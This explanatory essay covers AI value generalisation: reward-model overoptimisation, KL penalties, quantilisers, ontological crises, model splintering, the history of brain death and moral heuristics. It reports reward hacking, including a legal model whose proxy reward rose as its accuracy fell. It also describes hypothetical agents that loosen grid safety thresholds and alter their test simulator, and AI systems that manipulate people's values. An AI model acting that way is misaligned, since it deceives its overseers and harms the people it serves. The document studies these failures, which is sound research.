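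These proofs show that disastrous value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call their own construction unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know which errors training tends to produce, and the model does not cover this.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's values an objective must contain to be safe. They consider fixed objectives that score outcomes, such as the number of power cuts on an electricity grid. A very capable agent might reduce that number by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent agent, by contrast, would struggle to get any change accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely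 capable agent will do worse than one acting without any information unless its objective contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people value.

Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which rules out value generalisation. A second theorem allows knowledge to carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous. Neither theorem covers an agent that could extend values from one group to another, so the result also gives a reason to try to build one.

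### Evidence from reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model, in place of human judges, as its measure of true quality and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold score rose at first and then declined.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on these comparisons, used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions, and checked the choices with the gold model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

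√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the system may depart from its original behaviour. Increasing K beyond about log M risks over-optimising. Doubling the safe value of K therefore takes the square of the number of comparisons, so 1,000 would become a million.

In the experiments, √log M fitted the highest gain well. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse. On either logarithmic fit, extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns. But the gold model was an AI system, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

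In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model for legal reasoning raised its proxy reward but lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged by style would have thought the model was improving.

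### Shift from inside and outside

A company invented the device, and this external shift would have happened whatever the assistant did. But the parent has one because the assistant searched for high scores. The assistant caused a shift through that purchase, because it moved the parent into a kind of life absent from the assistant's training data.

A system can cause a shift while the rest of the world stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model trained against a reward model learns from its own answers. Each update changes the answers it will give next, so training can move its answers away from the kind that people originally judged.

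External shift can happen without optimisation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the sample of work on which developers validated a proxy can stop being representative of current work as software, tasks and the agents' permissions change. The family's move next door was an external shift.

Developers can tell whether search or a change in conditions is making a proxy worse by varying one at a time. If the proxy gets worse when they raise n (the number of candidate answers) on the same questions, search is responsible. If it gets worse on new questions with the same n, the change in questions is responsible. In practice the two effects often combine, since new technology adds options and search finds the ones that the proxy overrates most.

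### Can anything contain the problem?

One reply is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the best one. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. In the example with three answers, choosing from the top half would give the bad answer 4% of the time. The average true value would be 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n sampling achieves for any n.

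Marklund and colleagues prove a related general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information an objective contains about people's values, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than acting without information. But developers cannot work out the right amount from the law. To find it they have to measure true value, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations. Limiting optimisation also has a drawback, since people want very capable systems partly to find things nobody has thought of, such as a cure for cancer.

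Developers of language models commonly add a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability P(x) that the trained model gives each answer x with the original model's probability Q(x):

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Always giving the bad answer in the earlier example has a KL divergence of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, compared with 0.7 for always giving the good answer. The bad answer scores only 0.02 higher, so even a very small KL penalty would make the good answer the better choice.

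The penalty works here because the bad answer is rare and its score is only slightly too high. If errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get a high average score by very occasionally giving answers that are vastly overrated. An answer that scores a million raises the average by 10 if the system gives it once in 100,000 times, and such a small change in behaviour may incur almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that some systems could get arbitrarily high scores this way, with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the original model.

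They found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. They searched for text with an unusually high score, but using the best example they found for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They also prove that optimisation with a KL penalty produces real gains when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But they think errors are not independent of true value in practice, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

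Staying close to the original model did not protect the legal model in *Better Call Reward*. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, when its logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007. A KL penalty also does not protect against external shift. For example, an assistant that stays close to its old menus will keep serving cake after the parent develops diabetes.

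Fresh feedback can help with both kinds of shift. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human judgements slows over-optimisation, though each further round helps less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement for as long as some features matter clearly more than others. The guarantee requires the person to give the system, at each update, a proxy containing the features that matter most at that moment. It also requires that the system waste no resources and change the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated. If the system can also hold every omitted feature constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

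It is difficult to hold omitted features constant when nobody has a list of them. The person must also remain able to change the proxy or switch the system off. Someone who reviews the parent's care each month might notice that visits are becoming less frequent in time to invite the family back. But they would miss any loss that nobody thought to check for, and the review would come too late if the harm was already irreversible.

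## What happens when the concepts behind a value stop fitting the world?

For most of history, a doctor who found no heartbeat or breathing could conclude that the patient was dead. A brain without blood dies within minutes, and without signals from the brain the lungs and heart soon stop. Ventilators, which push air into the lungs, broke this connection. The first mass-produced model appeared in 1955, and hospitals began to have patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. The word "dead" no longer divided patients clearly into two groups, and this happened without anyone optimising anything, unlike in the case of the assistant that bought the device.

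In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School described how to recognise a brain that would never work again. The patient does not react even to intense pain, makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

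Whether patients in this state ever wake up is a medical question, and a single recovery would have counted against the committee's answer. But the committee also proposed that doctors declare these patients dead, and no test could show that this was correct. It gave two practical reasons: the burden on patients, families and hospitals, and the controversy the old criteria could cause over organs for transplant. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog observes that the step from irreversible coma to death is not entirely intuitive. The committee advised doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone still legally alive.

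Courts had treated the old criterion as a plain fact. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a case about a couple who had been in a car crash. The husband died at the scene and the wife died 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same moment, but the court replied that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". Ten years later, Bruce Tucker had a severe brain haemorrhage, and surgeons in Virginia removed his heart without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, but the surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker was already dead when they operated (Clinton, 2025, *Defining Death Anew*).

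People still disagree about which loss matters. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the body still breathes unaided. Paul Byrne, a doctor who opposed the idea of brain death, held that death required at least the physical destruction of the entire brain. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980 that 37 US states now use, took a middle position, counting people as dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Clinton explains that its drafters avoided saying how the two criteria were related because taking a philosophical position would have lost them support. An attempt to revise the law began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without agreement.

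*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a mismatch between the law, which requires the loss of all brain functions, and clinical guidelines, which let doctors declare death while the brain still regulates some hormones. According to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, people in New Jersey with religious objections can insist on the older criterion, so two patients in the same condition may differ in whether they are legally dead.

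The older criterion is now in dispute too. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the US transplant network has approved its first national policy, effective 6 December 2026, on a procedure that restarts circulation in donors. Doctors declare a donor dead because circulation has stopped. Minutes later, surgeons block the vessels to the head and pump blood through the organs again. Bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that the organs come from "people who are no longer dead". Raymond Lynch, the federal official responsible for transplantation, considers the procedure ethical and points to the 109,000 Americans waiting for organs. Both know that the donor's blood is moving again, but they disagree about what this implies.

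### Carrying a goal into a new world model

The ventilator created a new kind of patient, but a concept can also fail in familiar surroundings when an agent replaces the theory it uses to describe them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is a world model, and the crisis arises because the agent's goal refers to things that the new model may not contain. De Blanc's human example is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith.

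De Blanc's main example is an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its designers could have avoided the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent will have under any theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

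De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a value function that scores the states of O₀. The agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that it can score a new state by looking up its old counterpart. Often there is no exact counterpart, so φ assigns probabilities to several old states and the agent takes the average:

new score of x = Σ φ(s | x) U(s), summed over the old states s.

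To find φ, de Blanc compares the two models' predictions. The agent could predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it could translate its situation into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. De Blanc looks for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that minimises the mismatch between these predictions, measured by KL divergence. The maps must also preserve predictions about what the agent will observe.

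In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. A simple search, run ten times, produced the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing second from the left.

| New position | Old counterpart | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was second from the left |
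|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly because the right-hand end looks the same in both models. With the other goal, the middle position becomes half as good as the target. This is harmless in a corridor, but the same method could fail for a patient on a ventilator who has a pulse, like the living, but never responds, like the dead. It might classify the patient as "half alive", which would not tell a surgeon whether to operate. The method matches states by how they behave, and the features that best predict behaviour may not be the ones people had reason to value.

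De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and as a way to open the subject. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. It also translates only the values an agent already has. One critic imagined a robot designed to be cautious about gambling with one resource. If it discovered a second resource, its old goal would not determine how cautious to be with that one.

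Another critic doubted that such a crisis could occur in an agent whose beliefs and goals share one fixed vocabulary, because the agent could never abandon that vocabulary. It would either grow more and more confused or build its quantum physics out of the old parts, and the goal would apply as before. The critic thought that value generalisation mattered well beyond ontological crises, and that a system that had generalised its values well until then would very probably survive a change of physics. That is plausible for physics, but doctors had applied the concept of death successfully for centuries and still did not know what to do with the patients on ventilators.

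### How a value splinters

Armstrong's account of model splintering starts from the idea that most words refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. It covers changes as different as new patients and new physics. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept except mathematical ones can splinter. They imagine a police AI that has learned that death means a stopped heart, and so arrests heart-transplant surgeons.

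Armstrong describes a model as

M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features, such as heartbeat or temperature. E is the set of environments in which the model works. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In Newtonian physics, for example, F includes mass and velocity, E excludes speeds close to that of light, and Q contains the laws of motion.

A refined model M\* covers everything M covers and improves on it, usually by being more accurate or adding features. A map q takes M\* back to M by ignoring whatever M does not include.

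Now suppose that a hospital's AI system has a reward function R, which gives one point for each living patient, and that its old model records only heartbeats. The refined model also records brain function. The system needs a new reward function R\* that agrees with R on all the old cases, so that R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every such case e. Armstrong calls any R\* that does this a refactoring of R. At least two are available:

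| Patient | Heart beating? | Brain working? | Reward for heartbeat | Reward for brain function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Dead before ventilators existed | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| On a ventilator, brain permanently stopped | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| In heart surgery, on a bypass machine | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Both rules, and any weighted average of them, fit the first two rows, which were the only kinds of patient in the old model. The rules differ on the other rows, which is what Armstrong means by splintering. This is underdetermination again, but the parent's assistant had contentment and contact as separate features to weigh from the start, while the hospital's system had a single feature that turned out to stand for two different things.

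New features do not always cause trouble. If the refined model added blood groups, the obvious extension of R would ignore them. Physicists refined the ideal gas law by allowing for the size of molecules, which differs from gas to gas, but the concept of pressure stayed the same for ordinary purposes.

The definition so far implies that every refinement splinters every reward, because contrived rules, such as one that rewards brain function except in bed nine, also fit the old cases. Armstrong therefore counts only "natural" refactorings, which are simple to define and agree closely with the old rewards. A reward splinters if it has no natural refactoring, or if it has several that differ substantially. Armstrong admits that "simple" and "closely" are vague and that the result depends on which features the model uses, so splintering is a matter of degree.

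One way to measure the degree is to ask how much a compromise would cost. Let f(r) be the weight given to a candidate reward function r, which is higher if r is simple and fits the labelled cases, and let m(r) be the most that a system could expect to score by pursuing r alone. Armstrong's measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

Suppose the hospital can support only one of the last two patients in the table, and each rule has a weight of ½. Each rule can score 1 when pursued alone, so the first term is ½ + ½ = 1. Supporting either patient scores ½ under the averaged rule, so the measure is 1 − ½ = ½. If the hospital could support both patients, one plan would satisfy both rules and the measure would be 0. Splintering would then exist in principle but would not affect the decision.

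The order in which a system learns can hide the problem. Suppose the hospital's system still records only heartbeats when it first classifies patients on ventilators, so it counts them as living. When it later learns about brain function, heartbeat looks like the established rule because the system has already used it for these patients. But the original cases gave no reason to choose heartbeat over brain function. Armstrong recommends checking each new model against the original training cases, because a series of steps that each look natural can lead to an arbitrary result.

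Armstrong also imagines programmers in earlier periods building powerful AI. Homer might have told it to increase people's honour. People in honour cultures would probably have thought honour was a single, well-defined thing, but the word has since covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in Victorian England, might have told it to protect women, at a time when wearing dresses went with being unable to vote. Present-day programmers who asked for happiness would face the same problem. Telling Homer to use modern concepts would not help, because those will also split into separate meanings.

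Some extensions are still clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happiness. Where an extension is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, Armstrong thinks people will have to choose. The choice matters more for a value than for a description. Psychologists might find it useful to exclude people who cannot form new memories from their definition of "true happiness". But an AI system that aimed to increase true happiness under that definition could sacrifice those people's happiness for anything else.

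### Is this just another distribution shift?

Franklin and colleagues treat splintering as a kind of out-of-distribution behaviour, and Armstrong originally introduced it in similar terms. A reader objected in the comments that the two can occur separately. For example, an image classifier trained on black cats and white dogs might learn to tell them apart by colour. If it is then shown a white cat, it is out of distribution and will probably make a mistake, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. On this reader's view, splintering happens when a learning system revises its own model, which a shift in its inputs need not cause.

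Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might also work for the other. The reader agreed that the options, such as switching the system off, are much the same once it is in trouble. Prevention differs because developers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling where they use the system or by teaching it to detect them, while guarding against a harmful revision requires changing how the system learns.

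De Blanc's example supports the objection. The agent's room is the same before and after it learns quantum physics, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not go off when the agent's goal lost its meaning. Armstrong makes a related point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics without registering anything special, because the move is just another change in the probabilities it assigns to programs.

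The distinction is harder to apply to real systems. The reader acknowledged that most neural networks have a fixed set of features and store everything they learn in adjustable numbers, so the same event can be described as a change of concepts or a change of probabilities. The causes also combine, as when ventilators brought doctors a new kind of patient and doctors responded by revising their concept of death.

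### Unexpected plans and new moral questions

Armstrong separates two kinds of surprise with a story about an AI chief executive. Its developers have trained it on examples of good and bad decisions to maximise the company's share price, and have stopped it from hacking the stock ticker. It starts to make teddy bears that are partly sentient because they contain tissue cloned from human brains. The bears work as personal assistants and companions, and the company gives prototypes to its shareholders. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. The AI had planned for the company to close and for its shareholders to benefit. They now own the only such bears in existence, which gives them prestige, and the bears turn out to be sympathetic listeners who are excellent at managing their owners' social media.

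Nobody expected a chief executive to benefit shareholders by destroying the company, but people can judge that part of the plan with values they already have. They can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare this with the value of the lost shares. If the AI system gets the comparison wrong, the shareholders can correct it.

Making the bears raises a different question, which few people have ever considered: whether it is acceptable to grow a partly sentient servant from human tissue. People would compare it with keeping pets, medical research or slavery, and Armstrong thinks their verdict could depend on which comparison came to mind first. They would also want to know whether the bears suffer and what the bears prefer. But the answers might not be enough, because the shareholders have no settled view for the AI system to discover.

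One rough test, then, is whether the people affected would agree once they knew all the facts. If they would not, asking them more questions may only show how their answers vary with the wording. The test is rough because the two kinds of surprise can overlap. For example, some shareholders may never have asked themselves whether prestige is a fair substitute for savings.

Armstrong expects a very capable AI system to face such questions constantly, since even a good plan will have strange side effects. For example, a company that never makes bears may hire someone who uses the salary to make them at home. The system could avoid hiring that person, but this would make its plan somewhat worse, and it would need a view about the bears to decide whether that was worthwhile.

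### Minds that people could copy or design

An uploaded mind would be a computer simulation of someone's brain, detailed enough to think and remember as that person did. Suppose a woman undergoes a scan that destroys her brain, and the upload then talks to her family. She is dead under either criterion of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, since her circulation and all her brain functions have irreversibly stopped. She is also dead under Byrne's criterion. On Veatch's view she may have survived, if the upload is conscious and its consciousness is hers. Veatch's opponents in the 1970s thought his criterion counted people as dead too soon, but here it is the only one of these criteria under which she could still be alive.

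Some of the resulting problems are merely unexpected. If a company runs two copies of her, both will remember buying her house, but she could have left instructions about the house before the scan, as people do in a will. But suppose she agreed that the company could delete one copy after a month, and that copy, after a month of its own experiences, refuses. Ordinarily, consent binds the person who gave it, so nobody has had to decide whether it binds everyone who remembers giving it. Discovering that the copy is conscious would make the question more serious but wouldn't answer it.

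Beings designed to want servitude would raise a similar problem for the belief that slavery is wrong. Historically, slaves were owned, forced to serve and made to suffer, so people could condemn slavery without deciding which of these made it wrong. A designed servant might be owned and yet delighted to serve. Keeping such a servant would be wrong if the objection to slavery is that it treats a person as property, but not if the objection is that it forces people to act against their wishes. A third view, that nobody should shape another mind for their own convenience, implies that designing the servants was wrong. But it gives little guidance once they exist, because freeing them would frustrate what they want and altering their wants would repeat the original wrong.

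Armstrong points out that people can avoid the question by never building such beings. But they have to recognise the case in time, and the AI chief executive had already handed out its bears when the government acted.

### Would capable learners find the same concepts?

De Blanc's method optimistically assumes that two accurate models of the same reality will resemble that reality, and therefore each other. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, is a broader version of this idea. It holds that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, and that the few that do can be summarised briefly. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict nearly everything it does to its surroundings. Any capable learner would benefit from finding these summaries,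 so people, AI systems and perhaps aliens should arrive at roughly the same concepts.

If so, many ontological crises would be mild. Physicists replaced the theory that explained temperature, and thermometers kept working. De Blanc's agent would find that quantum physics also includes the concept of temperature, and could keep its room warm without working out what atoms are.

We have some reason to extend this hope to moral concepts. Pain, promises and betrayal affect what people do, so an AI system that predicts people well will need something like these concepts. Language models also pick up moral concepts in pretraining, so it would be surprising if a capable model had no concept of cruelty.

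But agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of a shared concept, whether of death or of happiness. Before ventilators, two doctors could have agreed about every death even if one checked for a pulse and the other checked whether the patient's pupils reacted to light.

The most useful way to categorise things also depends on the purpose. Armstrong notes that nationality is essential for understanding history and almost useless in genetics, while the reverse is true of eye colour. People may have good reason to draw the line between life and death in different places, depending on whether they want to predict how a body will behave, need an organ or are grieving.

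Even complete convergence on concepts would leave some disputes about values unresolved. Heart function and brain function are both good natural concepts, and doctors on every side of the debate over how to define death understand both. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system is more likely to understand both concepts too, and to be able to tell people exactly how their definitions differ. But that is no reason to expect the system to find another natural concept that shows which definition people should have meant.

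## How well do people extend their own values to new situations?

Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors, courts and families had to decide for themselves whether such a patient was dead. AI systems learn values from human judgements like these, so they can also learn the mistakes people make about unfamiliar cases.

In a 2003 experiment, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. A driver who had a serious accident in the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. In the second car the chance was 1%, but there was a further 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill the driver. More than two-thirds of people chose the first car, almost doubling their risk. People who faced a plain choice between 2% and 1.01% picked the lower risk, so confusion about the numbers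 doesn't explain the result.

### Rules of thumb that misfire

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes the choice to a moral heuristic, a quick rule that works well in the conditions that shaped it. The rule here is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them, which makes sense for a babysitter who neglects a child or a guard who steals. An airbag cannot be disloyal, but people feel betrayed when one kills its owner. They then respond to the betrayal instead of answering the harder question of how to stay safe.

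Sunstein suspects that many firm moral convictions work this way. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. In one version, a higher penalty would lead to safer products. In another, a higher penalty would probably make the company stop production, leaving only less safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions. They seem to have considered how outrageous the company's conduct was and ignored what the penalty would do.

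Calling a reaction a misfire assumes a standard of correctness, and people disagree about the standard. We can judge the car buyers by their own standard, because they presumably want to survive. But someone who thinks that punishment should fit the offence whatever the results will see nothing wrong with the judges' answers. A utilitarian can describe respect for rights as a crude shortcut to well-being, and a believer in rights can reply that utilitarianism is the shortcut, usually right but occasionally monstrous.

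Sunstein knows this, and in *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics* (2005), a reply to critics, he maintains that people can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. He proposes a modest standard, that consequences count for something alongside rights and other considerations. Another legal scholar, Matthew Adler, objected that this standard is too modest to identify errors. The judges could accept it and still say that what the company deserved counted for more. A standard that gave consequences enough weight to overrule the judges would be contentious again.

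Answers that conflict with each other are better evidence of error than answers that conflict with somebody's theory. One series of surveys implied that people value saving one life today as much as saving 45 lives in 100 years. Yet most people say that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years are equally bad. Part of the gap may come from a belief that future medicine would save some of the people in the future anyway. Sunstein thinks the wording matters so much because few people have thought about the question. A reward model trained on either set of answers would learn a definite exchange rate between present and future lives, and its data would contain no sign that another wording gives a different rate.

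He concludes that philosophers should stop building theories on reactions to exotic cases, such as whether to torture a child if Martians would otherwise destroy the world. But he does not tell people to give up their rules of thumb, because someone who decides each case on its merits may do worse than someone who follows a crude rule, especially when their own interests are at stake.

The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory around this trade-off in 1981. At the everyday level, people follow simple rules from their upbringing, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they decide which rules are worth having, and what to do when two conflict, by giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness could manage with critical thinking alone, but humans need both levels. Hare would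 not be troubled if a critical verdict about a bizarre case felt wrong, because people's feelings are trained on ordinary cases.

Hare's theory has the standard that Sunstein tries to do without, and it implies that people should think critically about their rules again when technology changes. But the standard is utilitarian, so people who reject utilitarianism need not accept the corrections. It also has gaps in strange cases. The player who could delete one of two identical copies of a game full of sentient creatures would have to know whether identical preferences count once or twice, and weighing everyone's preferences equally does not settle that.

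### When to distrust a reaction

Joshua Greene, a philosopher turned neuroscientist, has tried to say when people should stop relying on their moral reactions. He compares the mind to a camera in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). Its automatic settings are fast but inflexible, and its manual mode, conscious reasoning, is slow but flexible. His argument concerns two kinds of moral judgement. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, while deontologists, as Sunstein explains in *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, think that an action can be wrong even when its results are good. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

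1. People should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Deontological judgements come from automatic emotional reactions, and consequentialist judgements come from conscious reasoning.
4. So people should trust consequentialist judgements more than deontological ones when they face unfamiliar moral problems.

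The claim about where the judgements come from rests largely on "trolley problems". In these, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but not of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, though the numbers are the same. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged such cases. Deontological answers correlated with activity in regions associated with emotion, and consequentialist answers with activity in regions associated with reasoning.

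This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Dale finds that only one of the six regions in the supposed emotional network is associated with emotion alone, and Greene's team found that region active during consequentialist judgements too. The first study's response-time result also depended on cases that nearly everyone rejected at once, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. People took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a harmful act at close quarters and 5.0 seconds to reject one, which suggested that approving meant overriding a reaction, but the team found no reliable difference without those cases.

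The premise about unfamiliar problems matters more for value generalisation, and it does not depend on brain scans. Greene argues that automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them. This can happen through evolution, as with the fear of snakes, through culture, as with the fear of guns among people whom no gun has ever harmed, or through personal experience, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people's reactions were reliable for a problem that is new in all three ways.

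Dale accepts that this sounds right but doubts that anyone can say which problems are unfamiliar. Someone learning to drive has never driven before, but has ridden in cars, played with toy cars and heard plenty of advice. Climate change is new to humanity but familiar to the daughter of two climate scientists. Greene suggests treating a problem as unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do even when they agree on the facts. Dale answers that people disagree about familiar problems too.

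A reaction can also be reliable in a situation that looks completely new. *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of cartoons. People who have never seen one can easily follow the movement on the screen, because the quick processes that track objects apply general principles. Nobody yet knows enough about the principles that produce moral reactions to tell whether those reactions will carry over in the same way.

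The notes offer a more practical test from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, in which an intuition deserves trust if it comes from experience that resembles the present case and included plenty of valid feedback. Chess masters' intuitions pass because they have seen thousands of similar positions and lost games when they misjudged them. Moral intuitions do badly even in familiar cases, because experience does not correct a wrong value. Hogarth's test is therefore a stronger reason for caution than Greene's, though it gives no reason to think conscious moral reasoning has had better feedback.

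Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, raises the objection about standards against Greene. Greene describes Joe and Jane, relatives who were separated in childhood, fall in love as adults and take precautions against having children with genetic diseases. Many people feel revulsion and condemn them. Greene argues that if this revulsion evolved to prevent birth defects, and there is no other reason to condemn the couple, people ought not to condemn them. Lott replies that this conclusion depends entirely on the last condition. A good reason to condemn the couple would remain good wherever the revulsion came from, and if there is no such reason, we can tell that the condemnation is unjustified without knowing how the revulsion evolved.

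Lott is right that the history of a reaction cannot replace moral argument. But moral arguments often rest on a judgement that simply seems right, and how much to trust that judgement depends partly on where it came from. Lott replies that philosophers have defended deontological principles with ideas that go well beyond reactions to particular cases, such as the idea that pushing the man off the footbridge uses him for a purpose he cannot share. The brain data do not show that automatic reactions produce ideas like this.

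Greene also thinks that reasoning depends on feelings. "Reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals," he told Harvard Magazine. People can use it to work out what an action will lead to and whether two beliefs are consistent, but their goals have to come from somewhere else. So when people switch to manual mode for a new problem, they still rely on values they acquired earlier.

### How far can reasoning carry people?

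Sunstein and Greene describe reactions that go wrong in particular kinds of case. Wei Dai suspects more broadly that human values make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and he thinks AI could quickly push people outside it. Even an AI system that was trying to help might give people so much power, so fast, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. While trying to find out what people most want, it would in effect be searching for the inputs on which their judgement fails. Dai thinks this already happens on a small scale, and that many ineffective charities succeed because they appeal to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good a donation does.

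An AI safety researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. He expected people's quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside their current environment, but was less sure that their explicit reasoning would fail. Human reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which it evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to those it learned from. People can also notice that a case is strange and think about it more slowly.

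Dai grants that careful discussion among friendly people might eventually reach the right answers. But it can go wrong for a long time first, and perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there. Just as an image can mislead perception, an extremely persuasive but wrong argument can mislead reasoning. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. This check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when confidence in one overrides the other. Dai cites Nazism and cults as cases in which human persuaders defeated this check, and expects it to be less reliable against a more powerful persuader.

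He also thinks that manipulating a person's values is easier than defending them. Someone who wants to change a person's values can check whether the person now holds the new ones, so an AI system could learn to do it by practice. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and success at that is harder to measure. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also end the person's moral development.

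Another participant told Dai that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the cases in which their values fail. If they can, the participant argued, their complete values include the correction, and an AI system that modelled those values accurately would learn it. This second possibility is more hopeful than Dai's picture, but people may recognise the failure too late. A gambler, for example, may recognise an addiction only after losing the house. An AI system that acted on what the gambler wanted while betting would have modelled those wants accurately but missed the later correction.

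Explicit reasoning has succeeded outside the ancestral environment, but most of the clear examples involve factual questions, where people can find mistakes by checking their conclusions against the world. It is harder to establish whether moral reasoning works as well in new situations, and history is the only long record of it.

### Progress or drift?

The rejection of slavery looks like the best example of moral reasoning extending people's values. Opposition to slavery was once rare and is now almost universal. One contributor to a discussion of AI values argued that almost nobody objected until the 18th century, though many people saw slaves suffer every day, and that explicit argument then extended people's concern to strangers, until some came to feel what they had at first only reasoned out. This overstates the earlier agreement, since slaves rebelled and the bishop Gregory of Nyssa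 condemned slave-owning outright in the fourth century.

Another contributor replied that such arguments succeed only if they appeal to something people already feel. Nobody campaigns, for example, for trees to have an even number of leaves. Movements have drawn on compassion, but also on spite and righteous indignation. On this view, human nature rules out some ways of extending values but leaves many open, so it may not determine where people end up.

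An ancient Egyptian might see only decline in the present, because hardly anyone worships the sun god Ra or attends to the *ba*, a part of the soul. Perhaps the Egyptian would come to agree with us after enough reflection, but people of any period would expect their ancestors to come to agree with them.

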